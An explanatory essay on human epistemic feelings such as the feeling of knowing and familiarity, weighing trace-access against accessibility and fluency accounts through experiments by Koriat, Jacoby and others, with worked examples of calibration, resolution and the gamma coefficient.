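# Do feelings of knowing and familiarity show that we have access to the processes behind our judgments?

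## What is a feeling of knowing, and what would it be to have access to the process behind it?

An epistemic feeling is an experience that seems to be about one's own knowledge, such as confidence in an answer or the sense of having met someone before.

A woman tries to recall an actor's name and can't, yet she is sure that she knows it and is close to remembering it. Psychologists call this the tip-of-the-tongue state. In the 1890s, William James described it as "a gap that is intensely active" (quoted in Koriat, 2000, *The Feeling of Knowing*). The gap is active in the sense that she immediately rejects a wrong name if someone suggests it, even though she can't supply the right one.

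A man on a bus sees a passenger he is sure he has seen before, but he can't think where. The passenger is his butcher, away from the shop. The example comes from the psychologist George Mandler. *The Butcher on the Bus* (MacLeod, 2020) recounts how Mandler's 1980 article distinguished recognising something by familiarity from recognising it by recollection.

To a native speaker of English, "purple old cute house" sounds wrong, and "cute old purple house" sounds right. Most speakers put adjectives in the right order without being aware that they have this ability, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

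In each case the person makes a judgment without what would normally support it: the name itself, a memory of the earlier meeting, or the rule that the phrase breaks. Do reports of such feelings show that people have access to the process that produced the judgment, or only to its result?

In *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions*, Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014) define epistemic feelings as feelings that concern a person's own mental capacities and processes. Their examples include confidence, uncertainty, déjà vu and the sense of having forgotten something. In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) list 23 candidates from the research literature but acknowledge that some may not belong.

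The feeling of knowing is the sense that one knows, and could recognise, an answer one cannot now recall. Quiz contestants rely on something very close to it when they press the buzzer before recalling the answer, on a gut feeling that it will come. The name is slightly misleading because, as Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian note, the feeling concerns whether one can retrieve something from memory, and what one retrieves may be false. A person who has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can have a perfectly good feeling of knowing about the country's capital.

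People also reach conclusions about their own knowledge by reasoning. Koriat gives the example of an exam in which a student must answer eight questions out of twelve. Before starting on a question, she may consider how long she spent on the topic and how long ago she reviewed it, and conclude that she should do well. If asked, she can give these reasons. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, she can give few such reasons. Bits of the name may come to mind, but she generally cannot tell whether they are right or where they come from. A feeling can also outlast the judgment that normally accompanies it. As Butterfill points out in the course notes *Metacognitive Feelings*, a face may still feel familiar after you become convinced that you never met the person.

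### The person and the parts

Something happens in the man on the bus before the butcher's face strikes him as familiar. Neuroscientists will say that a brain region called the fusiform gyrus recognises faces, while other people would usually say that the man does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished these two kinds of description in 1969. A personal-level description attributes recognising, judging or remembering to the whole person. A subpersonal description attributes an operation that contributes to it to some part of the mind or brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the distinction with Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of working memory, which divides a person's ability to do mental arithmetic among components. One stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a central component coordinates the two.

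Bennett and Hacker objected that cognitive psychology, in talking this way, credits parts of the brain with what only a whole person can do. Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things enough like guessing and deciding to justify extending those words to them. The question of access does not depend on who is right, because we can replace "recognises" with "responds selectively to faces" and still ask whether the man can tell how that response came about.

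The difference between "subpersonal" and "unconscious" matters. On one view the encyclopedia describes, the capacity to order adjectives belongs to the speaker herself if it appears consistently in her speech, whether or not she is aware of it. Even if we grant that she, and not just some module in her, knows how to order adjectives, that gives us no reason to think she could say how the ordering is done.

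### Four things to have access to

Much of the disagreement about epistemic feelings arises because people use the word "access" to mean at least four different things.

| What the person might have access to | A name on the tip of the tongue | A phrase that sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | "I know this name" | "That is wrong" |
| How likely the verdict is to be right | "I usually get names like this back" | "I'd bet heavily on it" |
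| The cues it rests on | A first letter that came to mind; the speed with which it came | The position of the colour word |
| The operations that produced it | How the search ran, and how the cues combined into a feeling | How the words went through the language system, and what made it balk |

A person can have the items at the top of the table without those further down. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian describe how one of them arrived at an airport after a holiday in Madrid without his passport. He felt confident that he had seen it the night before, though all the available evidence was against him. Two weeks later, someone called from Madrid to say that the passport had been found behind a table in his hotel room. After the call, he remembered putting it on that table next to his luggage, and he must have knocked it off. At the airport, he had the verdict and a strong sense that it was right,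 but he couldn't recall the detail that would have supported it.

*The nature of epistemic feelings* (Arango-Muñoz, 2014) describes a similar case in mental arithmetic, where a person who has just done a sum in her head is conscious of the result and of its seeming right or wrong, but not of why it seems so. A person can also be conscious of a cue without being conscious of the operation that uses it. Someone trying to recall a name may notice that the letter K has come to mind but have no idea whether it made her feel any surer.

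A person can also learn how likely her judgments are to be right by keeping score. If she wrote down her hunches about names for a month and checked them, she would know how far to trust the next one. But she would know this from a record that her friends could read equally well. Here, access to the process means being able to tell which grounds and operations produced a judgment without inferring it from outside evidence such as this record.

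### The argument from accuracy

Many people find the following argument natural:

1. I can report the feeling.
2. The feeling is usually right.
3. So I have access to what produced it.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first step, and the second has decent support. In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) had people predict whether they would recognise items they could not recall. In two small experiments (22 and 16 participants), he found that the feeling was a relatively accurate indicator of what was in memory. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reviews many later results on confidence in general knowledge, perception, memory and eyewitness testimony, and in most of them confidence was also a relatively accurate indicator of whether people were right.

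The third step is appealing partly because in the tip-of-the-tongue state one seems to sense the missing word, whereas the exam student only infers that she should know the material. Koriat thinks this apparent directness gave rise to what psychologists call the trace-access view, on which a monitor in the mind detects the stored memory itself, the "trace", and produces the feeling of knowing. The view also explains why the feeling agrees with later performance, since both would depend on the strength of the same trace. Several authors inferred direct access from the accuracy of such judgments, and Koriat (1994) described the trace-access approach as the commonly held one. People reason similarly about witnesses when they suppose that a woman who is nearly always right about what happened in a room was there.

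The idea long predates experimental psychology. The philosopher Joëlle Proust, in The Brains Blog's *How does metacognition work?*, finds a version of it in Descartes, who held that the mind grasps simple ideas correctly because it intuits them as clear and distinct. She adds that Leibniz disagreed because he thought feeling certain was an unclear sign that shifted with people's whims.

One difficulty with appealing to a monitor is that the same question arises about the monitor. If I know that I know because the monitor knows, then how, as Koriat (2005) asks in *Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, does the monitor know? A defender could reply that a monitor, like a petrol gauge, need not know anything. That seems fair, but it brings out a more serious gap. In Hart's model, as Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian describe it, the mechanism has access to the contents of memory, while the person gets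 only the feeling. So the trace-access view could be entirely true, and could explain why her feelings are right, even if she knew nothing about how they are produced.

The argument seems weak when we consider the four objects of access separately. Her ability to report the feeling shows that she has access to the verdict. If the feeling is usually right, it carries information about the chance of being right, and perhaps she can use that information. But the conclusion is about cues and operations, which appear in neither premise.

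### Calibration and resolution

The second premise also needs to be more precise, because "usually right" can refer to either calibration or resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of success. When a well-calibrated person is 80 per cent confident in each of a set of answers, about 80 per cent of them are right. Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a feeling that is stronger for right judgments than for wrong ones has good resolution.

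Koriat gives an example of how calibration and resolution can differ. Suppose someone gets 60 per cent of a test right, and states 90 per cent confidence in every right answer and 89 per cent in every wrong one. She is very overconfident, but her resolution is perfect. If she instead said "60 per cent" every time, her calibration would be perfect, but her confidence would never distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

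For example, a woman might answer ten questions about capital cities, choosing from three cities each time, and rate her confidence in each answer as "high" or "low".

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 4 | 1 |
| Low confidence | 2 | 3 |

If "high" means 80 per cent and "low" means 40 per cent, she is perfectly calibrated, because she got four in five of her high-confidence answers right and two in five of her low-confidence ones. If she means 99 and 90 per cent, she is poorly calibrated, because her average confidence is 94.5 per cent and her success rate is 60. Her resolution is the same in both cases, because her confidence ranks her answers in the same order.

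Researchers on memory most often measure resolution with gamma, a coefficient that they take from the statisticians Goodman and Kruskal. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, set out the calculation. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. The pair is concordant if the right answer has the higher confidence, and discordant if the wrong one does. Pairs with equal confidence are ties, and the formula ignores them. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

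gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

Gamma runs from −1, where every untied pair is in the wrong order, to +1, where every untied pair is in the right order. In the example, each of the four high-confidence right answers pairs with each of the three low-confidence wrong answers, so C = 4 × 3 = 12. The one high-confidence wrong answer pairs with each of the two low-confidence right answers, so D = 1 × 2 = 2. Gamma is (12 − 2)/(12 + 2) = 10/14, or about 0.71.

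That figure is ordinary. Koriat reports a 1996 study he carried out with Morris Goldsmith, in which the average gamma between confidence and accuracy was .68 for general-knowledge questions with fixed alternatives and .87 for open-ended ones. This means that about 84 and 93.5 per cent of untied pairs, respectively, were in the right order. The participants also acted on their confidence. When they could choose which answers to volunteer, under a payoff that rewarded accuracy, the gamma between their confidence in an answer and their willingness to give it was .93 or higher.

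Gamma has known faults, and all of them appear in the example. Ten of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, which gamma leaves out. Dividing by all 24 pairs instead of the remaining 14 lowers the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.42. Coarse scales also raise gamma. In Higham and Higham's illustration, the same 50 ratings give .904 when sorted into ten bands and .932 when sorted into two. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that gamma also shifts with a person's general readiness to express high confidence. Someone too modest ever to say "high" would produce only ties, whatever she privately sensed. Guessing distorts gamma as well, a problem that Vuorre and Metcalfe (2022) examine for multiple-choice tests in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*. A lucky guess is recorded as a right answer with low confidence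 and counts against the guesser, even though she was correct to feel unsure.

### Two mechanisms, one table

The main reason for caution, beyond these faults, is that even a perfect measure of resolution would not show how the confidence came about, as the example of the ten capitals shows.

Suppose that a mechanism in the woman's head reads the stored answer. It produces high confidence when the city she picks matches a record in her memory, and low confidence when it doesn't. She has records for five of the ten countries. Four are correct, and the fifth is her old belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which also produces high confidence because it matches her answer. She has no record for the other five countries, so she guesses among the three cities with low confidence and gets two of the five right by luck. These results are the ones in the table above.

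Now suppose her confidence is set by a mechanism that registers only how fast an answer comes, without reading any stored answer. It produces high confidence for anything that arrives within two seconds. Four capitals that she learned well come quickly. So does Sydney, because she has heard of it far more often than Canberra. The remaining answers take longer, and two of them happen to be right. Every cell of the table is the same as before, and so are her calibration and her gamma. Yet this mechanism doesn't detect whether an answer is correct, or even whether it was in memory. It does well because quick answers are more often right than slow ones. Many psychologists now think that real epistemic feelings rest on cues of roughly this kind.

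A friend with a stopwatch could also get a gamma of 0.71 by writing "high" beside every answer she gives within two seconds and "low" beside the others. He has no access to the operations in her head, so the same score cannot show that she has access to them.

An experimenter could tell the two mechanisms apart, for instance, by making an answer come faster without adding anything to memory. Confidence should then rise if it depends on speed and stay the same if it depends on the stored record. But the woman herself, asked why she marked Sydney "high", might say under either mechanism that she just felt sure.

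## How can people tell that they know an answer they cannot recall?

A quiz contestant is asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. She can't recall the name, but she is sure she knows it. On the trace-access view, her feeling comes from a monitor that has detected the stored name. Hart, who proposed this view in 1965, thought such a monitor would be very useful because recall fails so often. She can stop searching and look the answer up if the monitor finds nothing, and she doesn't need to learn it again if the monitor finds something.

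Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, rejects Hart's view but uses a comparison to explain how a monitor could detect that the name is in memory without retrieving it. A computer disk has a directory that lists the names of its files, so you can check whether a file exists without opening it.

On Hart's view, checking the directory is separate from opening the file and comes first, so the feeling of knowing should not depend on how the search for the answer goes. If "Liechtenstein" keeps coming to mind and gets in the way of "Andorra", the monitor should still detect "Andorra". On this view, the search has stalled in the tip-of-the-tongue state, but the monitor is working normally.

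### What a failed search leaves behind

According to Koriat's accessibility model, a person can find out whether an answer is in her memory only by searching for it, and her feeling of knowing depends on what the search brings up. Someone trying to recall an actor's name may get the letter K, a sense that the surname is short, the title of a film, and the name of someone else who was in it. Both the amount of this material and how readily and vividly it comes to mind affect the feeling. She has no separate way to check whether the material is correct, so the letter K strengthens the feeling even if the name begins with B.

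The feeling is then a kind of forecast of later searches, based on this one. In Koriat's words, "If nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow." The forecast is usually accurate because, when someone has learned a name, the fragments that come to mind are more often right than wrong. But if the search brings up the wrong fragments, the feeling will be wrong too.

Earlier experiments seemed to support this idea but could not really test it. In 1973, Blake had people memorise three-letter strings, and found that they expected to recognise 32 per cent of the strings when they had recalled no letters correctly and 73 per cent when they had recalled two. However, Blake required everyone to write down three letters each time, guessing if necessary, so people wrote down as many letters when none were correct as when two were. If they felt surer when two were correct, they must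 have had some sign of which letters were right, and the experiment did not explain where that sign came from.

Koriat changed the procedure so that people reported only the letters they thought they remembered. Thirty students at the University of Haifa saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After each string, they spent 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words, then reported whatever letters they could, in any order. They earned a point for each correct letter, but lost all the points for that string if any letter was wrong. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of recognising the string among eight options, and took the recognition test.

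| Letters reported | Mean feeling of knowing | Strings recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

The feeling rose steeply with the number of letters students reported, and it predicted recognition with an average gamma of .55. But students who reported one letter expected to succeed about a fifth of the time and actually did so more than half the time. One letter alone would give a one-in-four chance of success in the sample item that Koriat prints, where each letter of the string appears in four of the eight options. Perhaps these students had held back letters they doubted. Their ratings did not reflect whatever extra memory they were drawing on, which is surprising if a monitor was checking what was in storage.

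The wrong letters provide a better test of Hart's view, because a monitor that detects the stored string should not respond to letters that aren't in it. Across all trials, feelings were weaker when there were more wrong letters, but this was because wrong letters tended to turn up when there were few right ones. Koriat therefore compared trials with the same number of right letters. In 19 of 20 such comparisons, the feeling was stronger when there were more wrong letters. Recognition, however, was lower in 15 of the comparisons, higher in four and tied in one. On two trials, a student reported all four letters of the previous string instead of the current one, and the average rating on those trials was 90.

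A second experiment used 24 students and five-letter strings. Wrong letters again went with stronger feelings of knowing, in 20 of 22 comparisons, but recognition was worse in only 14 of 24, which could easily be chance. So there is good evidence that wrong letters strengthen the feeling, but only mixed evidence that they go with worse recognition.

The feeling predicts recognition, even though wrong letters strengthen it, because most of the letters people reported were correct (88.8 per cent in both experiments). The total number of letters therefore depended mostly on how many correct ones came to mind. In the first experiment, the total correlated .83 with the number of correct letters and .00 with the number of wrong ones. A student who went by the total would predict recognition nearly as well as one who could count only the correct letters.

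Koriat also used these figures to test whether the students knew something that an outsider did not. He predicted recognition only from whether a student had reported at least three letters. The average gamma was .58 for this prediction and .55 for the students' own feelings of knowing. In the second experiment, the gammas were .56 and .47. An outsider who saw the reported letters could therefore predict a student's recognition about as well as the student could.

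That seems to conflict with a finding by Nelson and Narens (1990). They had one person watch another try to answer questions. The observer could see her face and how long she took, and predicted her later recognition better than chance but less well than she did herself. Koriat attributes her advantage to clues she had in mind that the observer couldn't see. In his own experiments the clues were letters on a screen, and the advantage disappeared. If he is right, people have privileged access to what a memory search brings up, since normally nobody else can tell that the letter K has come to mind. But this access doesn't extend to the store being searched or to how the clues turn into a feeling.

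One result fits Hart's account better. When students reported four letters, their average feeling-of-knowing rating was 88.6 if all four were right and 82.0 if at least one was wrong. The same pattern held for reports of three letters and of two. So the students had some sign of whether their letters were correct. Koriat thinks this sign was how quickly the letters came to mind. In the second experiment, he measured how long students took to say the first letter. Fully correct reports started sooner than equally long reports that contained an error, and students gave higher ratings after quick starts (43.1 on average) than after slow ones (38.8). Speed would explain the result without a monitor, but the evidence is only a correlation. Koriat did not vary this speed, so he couldn't rule out that the strength of the memory produced both the speed and the feeling.

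### When most of what comes to mind is wrong

The two accounts differ most where memory is misleading. Suppose a woman takes a test of 100 questions, first trying to recall each answer and later choosing among four options. Something comes to mind for 60 questions, and nothing does for the other 40. She judges that she knows an answer if anything comes to mind. When choosing, she picks whatever came to mind, which is always among the options, and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 of them right.

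| | 90% of the answers that come to mind are right | 20% are right |
|---|---|---|
| "I know it" (60 questions) | 54 correct (90%) | 12 correct (20%) |
| "I don't know it" (40 questions) | 10 correct (25%) | 10 correct (25%) |
| Gamma | 0.93 | −0.14 |

In the first case she would seem to have excellent insight into her own memory, but in the second she would do better to bet on the questions for which no answer comes to mind. She uses the same rule in both cases, and presumably has the same feeling. The rule predicts success only if more than a quarter of the answers that come to mind are right.

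The feeling can be accurate even on a hard test, because its accuracy depends on what proportion of the answers that come to mind are right, not on how many come to mind. If something came to mind for only 10 of the 100 questions, and nine of those answers were right, she would do badly overall, but her feeling would still separate questions with a 90 per cent success rate from questions with a 25 per cent rate.

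Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, looked for this pattern in general knowledge. He gave 36 psychology students 95 questions with one-word answers, including many that he expected to mislead them. The students tried to recall each answer, rated their chance of picking it out of four, and then took the four-choice test. Koriat classified the questions by the answers the whole group had given. Fourteen students named a first Roman emperor, but none gave the right answer, Augustus. Only six offered an original surname for Bob Dylan, but all six correctly said Zimmerman. Most answers were right for 52 questions and wrong for 37, which he called deceptive. He left out the other six, on which right and wrong answers were equally common.

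Over all 95 questions, the feeling of knowing appeared to predict success fairly well, with a gamma of .49. Gamma was .69 for the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers, but −.05, indistinguishable from zero, for the deceptive ones. When students felt surest about a deceptive question, they put their chance of success at 94 per cent on average but succeeded only 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing.

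This analysis could be circular, because a student's wrong answer both helped to label a question deceptive and counted against her feeling of knowing. Koriat therefore repeated it using only trials on which the student had given no answer. The gammas were .50 and −.05, so the answers some students gave predicted how accurate the feelings of knowing were among students who gave none. Using only these trials also removed a weakness of the letter experiments, in which students who had just reported four letters might have felt obliged to give a high rating.

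The accessibility model predicts that the link should reverse for deceptive questions, but in this experiment it only disappeared. Koriat suggested that the students had too much time to think. Someone who has lived in Canberra may have a strong feeling about the capital of Australia for good reasons. He also thought that a four-choice test left little room for scores to fall below chance. In a second experiment, 30 students heard each question and had five seconds to rate their chance of answering correctly on a two-choice test. For the deceptive questions, the wrong option was usually the most common mistake from before. Gamma for these questions was −.18, and it was negative for 24 of the 30 students. This effect is small, and a third experiment with only 18 students, who had 30 seconds per question, did not clearly reproduce it.

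The averages in the second experiment are more striking than the gamma. Koriat matched the deceptive questions with ordinary ones that people had answered about as often, and added a set that people rarely answered.

| Questions | Mean feeling of knowing (%) | Correct on the two-choice test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers, mostly right | 76.1 | 73.3 |
| Many answers, mostly wrong | 76.4 | 43.9 |
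| Hardly any answers | 58.7 | 45.1 |

Students felt equally sure about the first two sets, although they knew far more of the answers in one than in the other. They felt much surer about the deceptive questions than about the set that drew hardly any answers, but they did no better on the deceptive ones.

Hart's idea of a monitor could still hold if people had stored false answers, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, because the monitor would still have a record to find. But this explanation works much less well for some of the other questions. When the Israeli students were asked which American state Yale University is in, they gave nine different wrong answers. It is hard to believe that they had learned nine different falsehoods about Yale. More likely, the question made them think of American states, and some of them settled on one.

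### Familiar questions

People can also feel that they know an answer before they have had time to search for it. According to Lynne Reder's 1987 cue-familiarity account, this feeling depends on how familiar the question seems. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes several experiments that support this account. Reder had people judge how common words were, some of which later appeared in general-knowledge questions. People were more inclined to think they knew the answers to those questions, but they were no better at recalling or recognising the answers.

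Reder and Ritter found a similar result with arithmetic in 1992. Participants had to decide very quickly whether they already knew the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to work it out. After seeing 25 + 39, they were more likely to say that they knew 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, which they had never seen. They could not have learned the answers to these problems in the experiment, so recognising the numbers must have misled them.

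Metcalfe and colleagues (1993) tested the effects of the question and the answer separately, using two lists of word pairs in which the first word was the cue for the second. When people failed to recall a word from the second list, they had a stronger feeling of knowing if its cue had also appeared in the first list. Repeating the answers across the lists had no such effect. We would expect the opposite pattern if a monitor were detecting the answer in memory.

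These experiments are stronger evidence against Hart than the letter counts are, because the experimenters changed one thing and watched the feeling change. They show less clearly what produces the feeling, if not a monitor. As Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out, repeating the cue in one of Metcalfe's experiments also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. A familiar cue may therefore strengthen the feeling because it brings more to mind. Conversely, a name may seem familiar because thoughts about it come easily.

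Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that familiarity and accessibility are distinct and act at different stages. People first get a quick sense of how familiar a question is. If that sense is weak, they hardly search for the answer, and their feeling of knowing stays low. If it is strong, they search, and whatever they find strengthens the feeling further. A contrast between Yale and the College of William and Mary led them to this idea. Students asked which state a college is in have the same number of states to choose from in both cases. But those who had no answer for Yale put their chance of recognising the right state at 45 per cent on average, and only 8 per cent recognised it. A different group, asked about William and Mary, gave no answers at all and felt, correctly, that they didn't know.

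To test the proposal, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote sets of four questions like these:

| | Few candidates come to mind | Many candidates come to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar ballet | Who choreographed "Swan Lake"? | Who composed "Swan Lake"? |
| Unfamiliar ballet | Who choreographed "The Legend of Joseph"? | Who composed "The Legend of Joseph"? |

Other students had rated how familiar the names were and listed as many composers, choreographers and so on as they could in 40 seconds. Most people can think of more composers than choreographers. The accessibility model predicts that this will make them surer who wrote the music, because more names come to mind, even though they also have more names to choose between.

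Forty students each received half of the 72 questions. Their feeling of knowing was stronger when the ballet or other subject of the question was familiar (49 against 33 on average) and when there were many candidates (45 against 38). As predicted, the number of candidates mattered much more for familiar names than for unfamiliar ones. The students had little real knowledge to draw on, since they answered only 12 per cent of the questions and got three quarters of those wrong.

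The questions were not perfectly matched, because an earlier group had recalled the right answer somewhat more often when there were many candidates. A defender of Hart can't explain the pattern by saying that the feeling tracked this difference, because the difference was at least as large for unfamiliar names, where the feeling hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the test, they found the same pattern if students judged after a delay, but not if they judged at once. This fits the idea that the search takes time, but it also led Koriat and Levy-Sadot to conclude that accessibility has two variants.

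### Does the feeling depend on what memory contains?

On The Brains Blog, Joëlle Proust distinguishes three ways a person might judge that she knows a name she can't retrieve. She might look directly at what is in her memory. She might infer what is there from her sensations and background beliefs, using the same abilities she uses to work out what other people think, as Peter Carruthers's theory of self-knowledge suggests. Or she might have no access to the content and rely on subpersonal cues that predict whether she will retrieve the name.

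Proust defends the last of these, calling it "vehicle theory". The vehicle of a thought is the brain activity that carries it, as opposed to what the thought is about. You can sometimes tell from the rhythm of someone's typing that her work is going well, without seeing a word of it. Proust thinks the brain similarly predicts success from how soon the relevant activity starts and how intense and coherent it is. Feedback about success and failure gradually adjusts the weight given to these cues, which is why the feelings are generally reliable. *Are metacognitive feelings sensitive to beliefs and inferences?* states the strongest form of this view, that the mechanism behind these feelings has no access to the meaning of what is in memory. Arango-Muñoz also favours a mechanism that runs on rules of thumb, and argues against explaining the feelings by a person's beliefs or by an inner scanner.

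Proust relies partly on evidence from animals. She cites recordings from single brain cells in rats showing that the activity evoked by a perceptual decision carries cues to whether the decision is uncertain. She also argues that rodents and monkeys can predict whether they are right, though they can't read minds as we do, so this ability can't depend on applying mindreading to oneself. That is a serious problem for the view that all such judgments are self-interpretation. But a rat making a perceptual decision is doing something quite different from a woman trying to remember an actor's name, and evidence that the rat's brain uses such cues doesn't show that the woman's uses nothing else.

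Koriat's experiments support a weaker claim than vehicle theory makes. The letters his students reported were part of the content of their memories, even if the feeling depended mainly on how many there were. He found that students had no direct way of telling right letters from wrong ones. He also thinks that content matters more as a search goes on. A person may reject a fragment as implausible, or disregard a name once she realises she has just read it somewhere. Sometimes people have hardly any feeling of knowing. When asked how old Dwight Eisenhower was when he died, most people can only reason about whether they would recognise the right number. Koriat suggests calling the result a judgment of knowing instead of a feeling.

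This leaves room for a more modest version of direct access. Fragments usually come to mind because the item is in memory. Nearly nine in ten of the letters in the experiments came from the string that the student was trying to recall. Someone who recalls the K in the actor's name has already retrieved part of the name, so there seems little reason to call the K a cue separate from the memory. In a 1984 list of possible mechanisms, Nelson and two colleagues classified partial recall as a way of gaining access to the memory trace. On this view, partial recall would be enough to produce the feeling, without a special mechanism that has its own inputs.

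I think much depends on what "direct" means. If it means only that the stored item helps cause the feeling through its fragments, the accessibility model already includes that claim. But it could also mean that the feeling registers the right answer independently of whatever else the search brings up. The deceptive questions are strong evidence against that, as are the letters carried over from the previous string.

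The greater weight of correct letters does not clearly support either of these two readings. It may reflect how quickly the letters came to mind or, more directly, the strength of the memory.

Partial recall may be a kind of access to the item, but it need not reveal what the feeling of knowing is based on. In the third of his 1995 experiments, Koriat asked 18 students to write down every clue that came to mind when they couldn't recall an answer, such as letters, the number of syllables or similar-sounding words. They felt surer when they had written something down (70 per cent on average) than when they hadn't (59 per cent). But even when they had written nothing, they felt surer about questions that tended to draw answers from other people than about those that drew hardly any. They may have had clues they didn't record, since they wrote down only about one for every three of the questions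 that tended to draw answers. If they had no such clues, something they couldn't report was strengthening the feeling.

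## What makes a face or a word feel familiar?

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Titchener described a person who glances across a street, stops to look in a shop window, and then feels, while crossing, that they have crossed that street before. He thought that the glance had become disconnected from the crossing, so the person remembered it as part of an earlier occasion. In 1989, the psychologists Jacoby and Whitehouse tried to produce a similar illusion with words in experiments that Balota (2026) recounts in *Attention, memory and consciousness*.

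Participants studied a list of words, then judged whether each of a series of test words was "old" (on the list) or "new". Just before each test word, a preview word appeared, which was sometimes the same as the test word and sometimes different. In one condition, the preview lasted only 50 milliseconds (16 in a second experiment), and nobody told the participants about it. In the other, it stayed up long enough to read.

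A matching preview that people didn't notice made them more likely to call the test word old, even if it had never been on the list, while one they noticed made them less likely to. In the first experiment in Higham and Vokey's (2000) *Judgment heuristics and recognition memory*, people wrongly called 36 per cent of new words old after a brief matching preview and 24 per cent after a long one. In the second, the figures were 26 and 21 per cent.

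Jacoby and Whitehouse explained this by fluency, the speed or ease with which the mind processes something. Seeing TABLE for an instant makes it easier to read TABLE a moment later. Studying the word earlier in the session has the same effect, so ease is usually a fair sign that a word was on the list. People who don't notice the preview attribute the extra ease to having studied the word. The wrong letters in Koriat's experiments misled people in much the same way, because a cue that is usually reliable can also have a misleading source.

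Participants who saw the long preview knew that it might have helped them, and they discounted it. If they could have told how much of the ease came from the preview, they would have subtracted only that amount, and a matching preview would have made no difference. Instead they subtracted too much. They seem to have corrected for the effect they assumed the preview had, because they couldn't sense its actual effect.

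Ease can also make people less likely to judge a word familiar. Higham and Vokey had 27 students study 74 words and then judge whether each of 148 words was old, meaning that it had been on the list. Before each judgment, the students tried to name a brief preview of the word. With the shorter previews, they called studied words old 77 per cent of the time if they had named the preview and 66 per cent if they hadn't. Higham and Vokey think that students took their success in naming a preview as a sign that the word had been on the list. When some previews lasted a quarter of a second, which gave students an obvious reason for their success, naming the preview made them less likely to call the word old. Differences between words wouldn't explain this reversal, even if some words are easier both to name and to call old.

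Bernstein and Welch (1991), in *Awareness, False Recognition, and the Jacoby-Whitehouse Effect*, replicated the illusion but found that people could correctly judge whether a short preview matched the test word far more often than chance. So the short previews were not wholly unconscious. People could access the cue when asked about it, but they failed to connect it with their impression of the next word.

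The illusion extends beyond memory for lists. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had people read 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and told them afterwards that none of the names was famous. People who had listened for certain digits while reading were later more likely to judge these names famous than new names. People who had given the names their full attention were less likely to judge them famous than new names, presumably because they remembered where they had seen them. A delay can have the same effect as distraction. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (Jacoby, Brown and colleagues, 1989), names that people had read once seemed famous 24 hours later, but not on an immediate test.

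### Why friends don't feel familiar

Ease of processing isn't enough to make something feel familiar. Your own kitchen is easy to process and, in a sense, more familiar than anywhere else, but you don't usually have a feeling of familiarity when you walk into it. A man who sees his butcher on the bus has a strong feeling of familiarity, but he has none when he sees the butcher behind the counter.

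Whittlesea and Williams (1998), in *Why Do Strangers Feel Familiar, but Friends Don't?*, argued that something feels familiar when it is easier to process than we expected. You expect to recognise your wife at home, so you don't notice how easily you do it. On a bus full of strangers, you don't expect to recognise anyone, so you notice when a face is easy to process. To test this, they gave people a memory test that mixed ordinary words with two kinds of invented word, some easy to pronounce, like HENSION, and some awkward, like STOFWUS. People read the ordinary words fastest, but the new items they most often mistook for ones they had seen before were those like HENSION, which they read more smoothly than they would expect to read a meaningless string.

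In *The source of feelings of familiarity* (2000), the same two researchers reported that items which felt strongly familiar on their own felt new when they appeared in a rhyming or meaningful context. Their proposal accounts for this if the context changes how easily people expect to process the item. In *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001), they extended the idea to material other than language. In their account, the mind constantly checks how coherent its processing is and looks for a cause when something doesn't fit. The feeling of familiarity arises when the mind attributes the discrepancy to past experience.

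Surprise may not be the only explanation for the errors with invented words. The psychologist Greene, who studied the same bias, thought that invented words simply are more familiar than real ones in a memory test. Goldinger and Hansen found that people more often called a word old if their chair gave a barely perceptible buzz as the word appeared, but not when the buzz was obvious. This is hard to explain by ease alone, since a buzzing chair seems unlikely to make a word easier to read. Perhaps almost any faint sensation without an obvious source can make a word feel familiar if the person is already wondering whether she has seen it before.

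On all these accounts, the feeling is caused by something happening now, such as a word being easier to process than usual, but the judgment is about the past. Someone who says "I've seen that before" isn't reporting ease or surprise, and may not have noticed either. In the lecture notes *What Are Metacognitive Feelings?*, Butterfill compares familiarity to the sensation of an electric shock. How the shock feels depends on the current, but you can't tell from the sensation alone that electricity caused it. You have to learn that, as you would learn the cause of anything else.

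### What a false alarm measures

One objection to using these experiments as evidence about insight is that nobody asks participants how a word felt or why they think it felt that way. A false alarm, in which a participant wrongly calls a word old, is a mistake about the word. She might be wrong that TABLE was on the list but right, if asked, that it seemed old because it was easy to read.

Perhaps she didn't even have a stronger feeling. Researchers on recognition separate how well people tell old items from new ones from how readily they say "old". If H is the proportion of old items that someone calls old, F is the proportion of new items that she calls old, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

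d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

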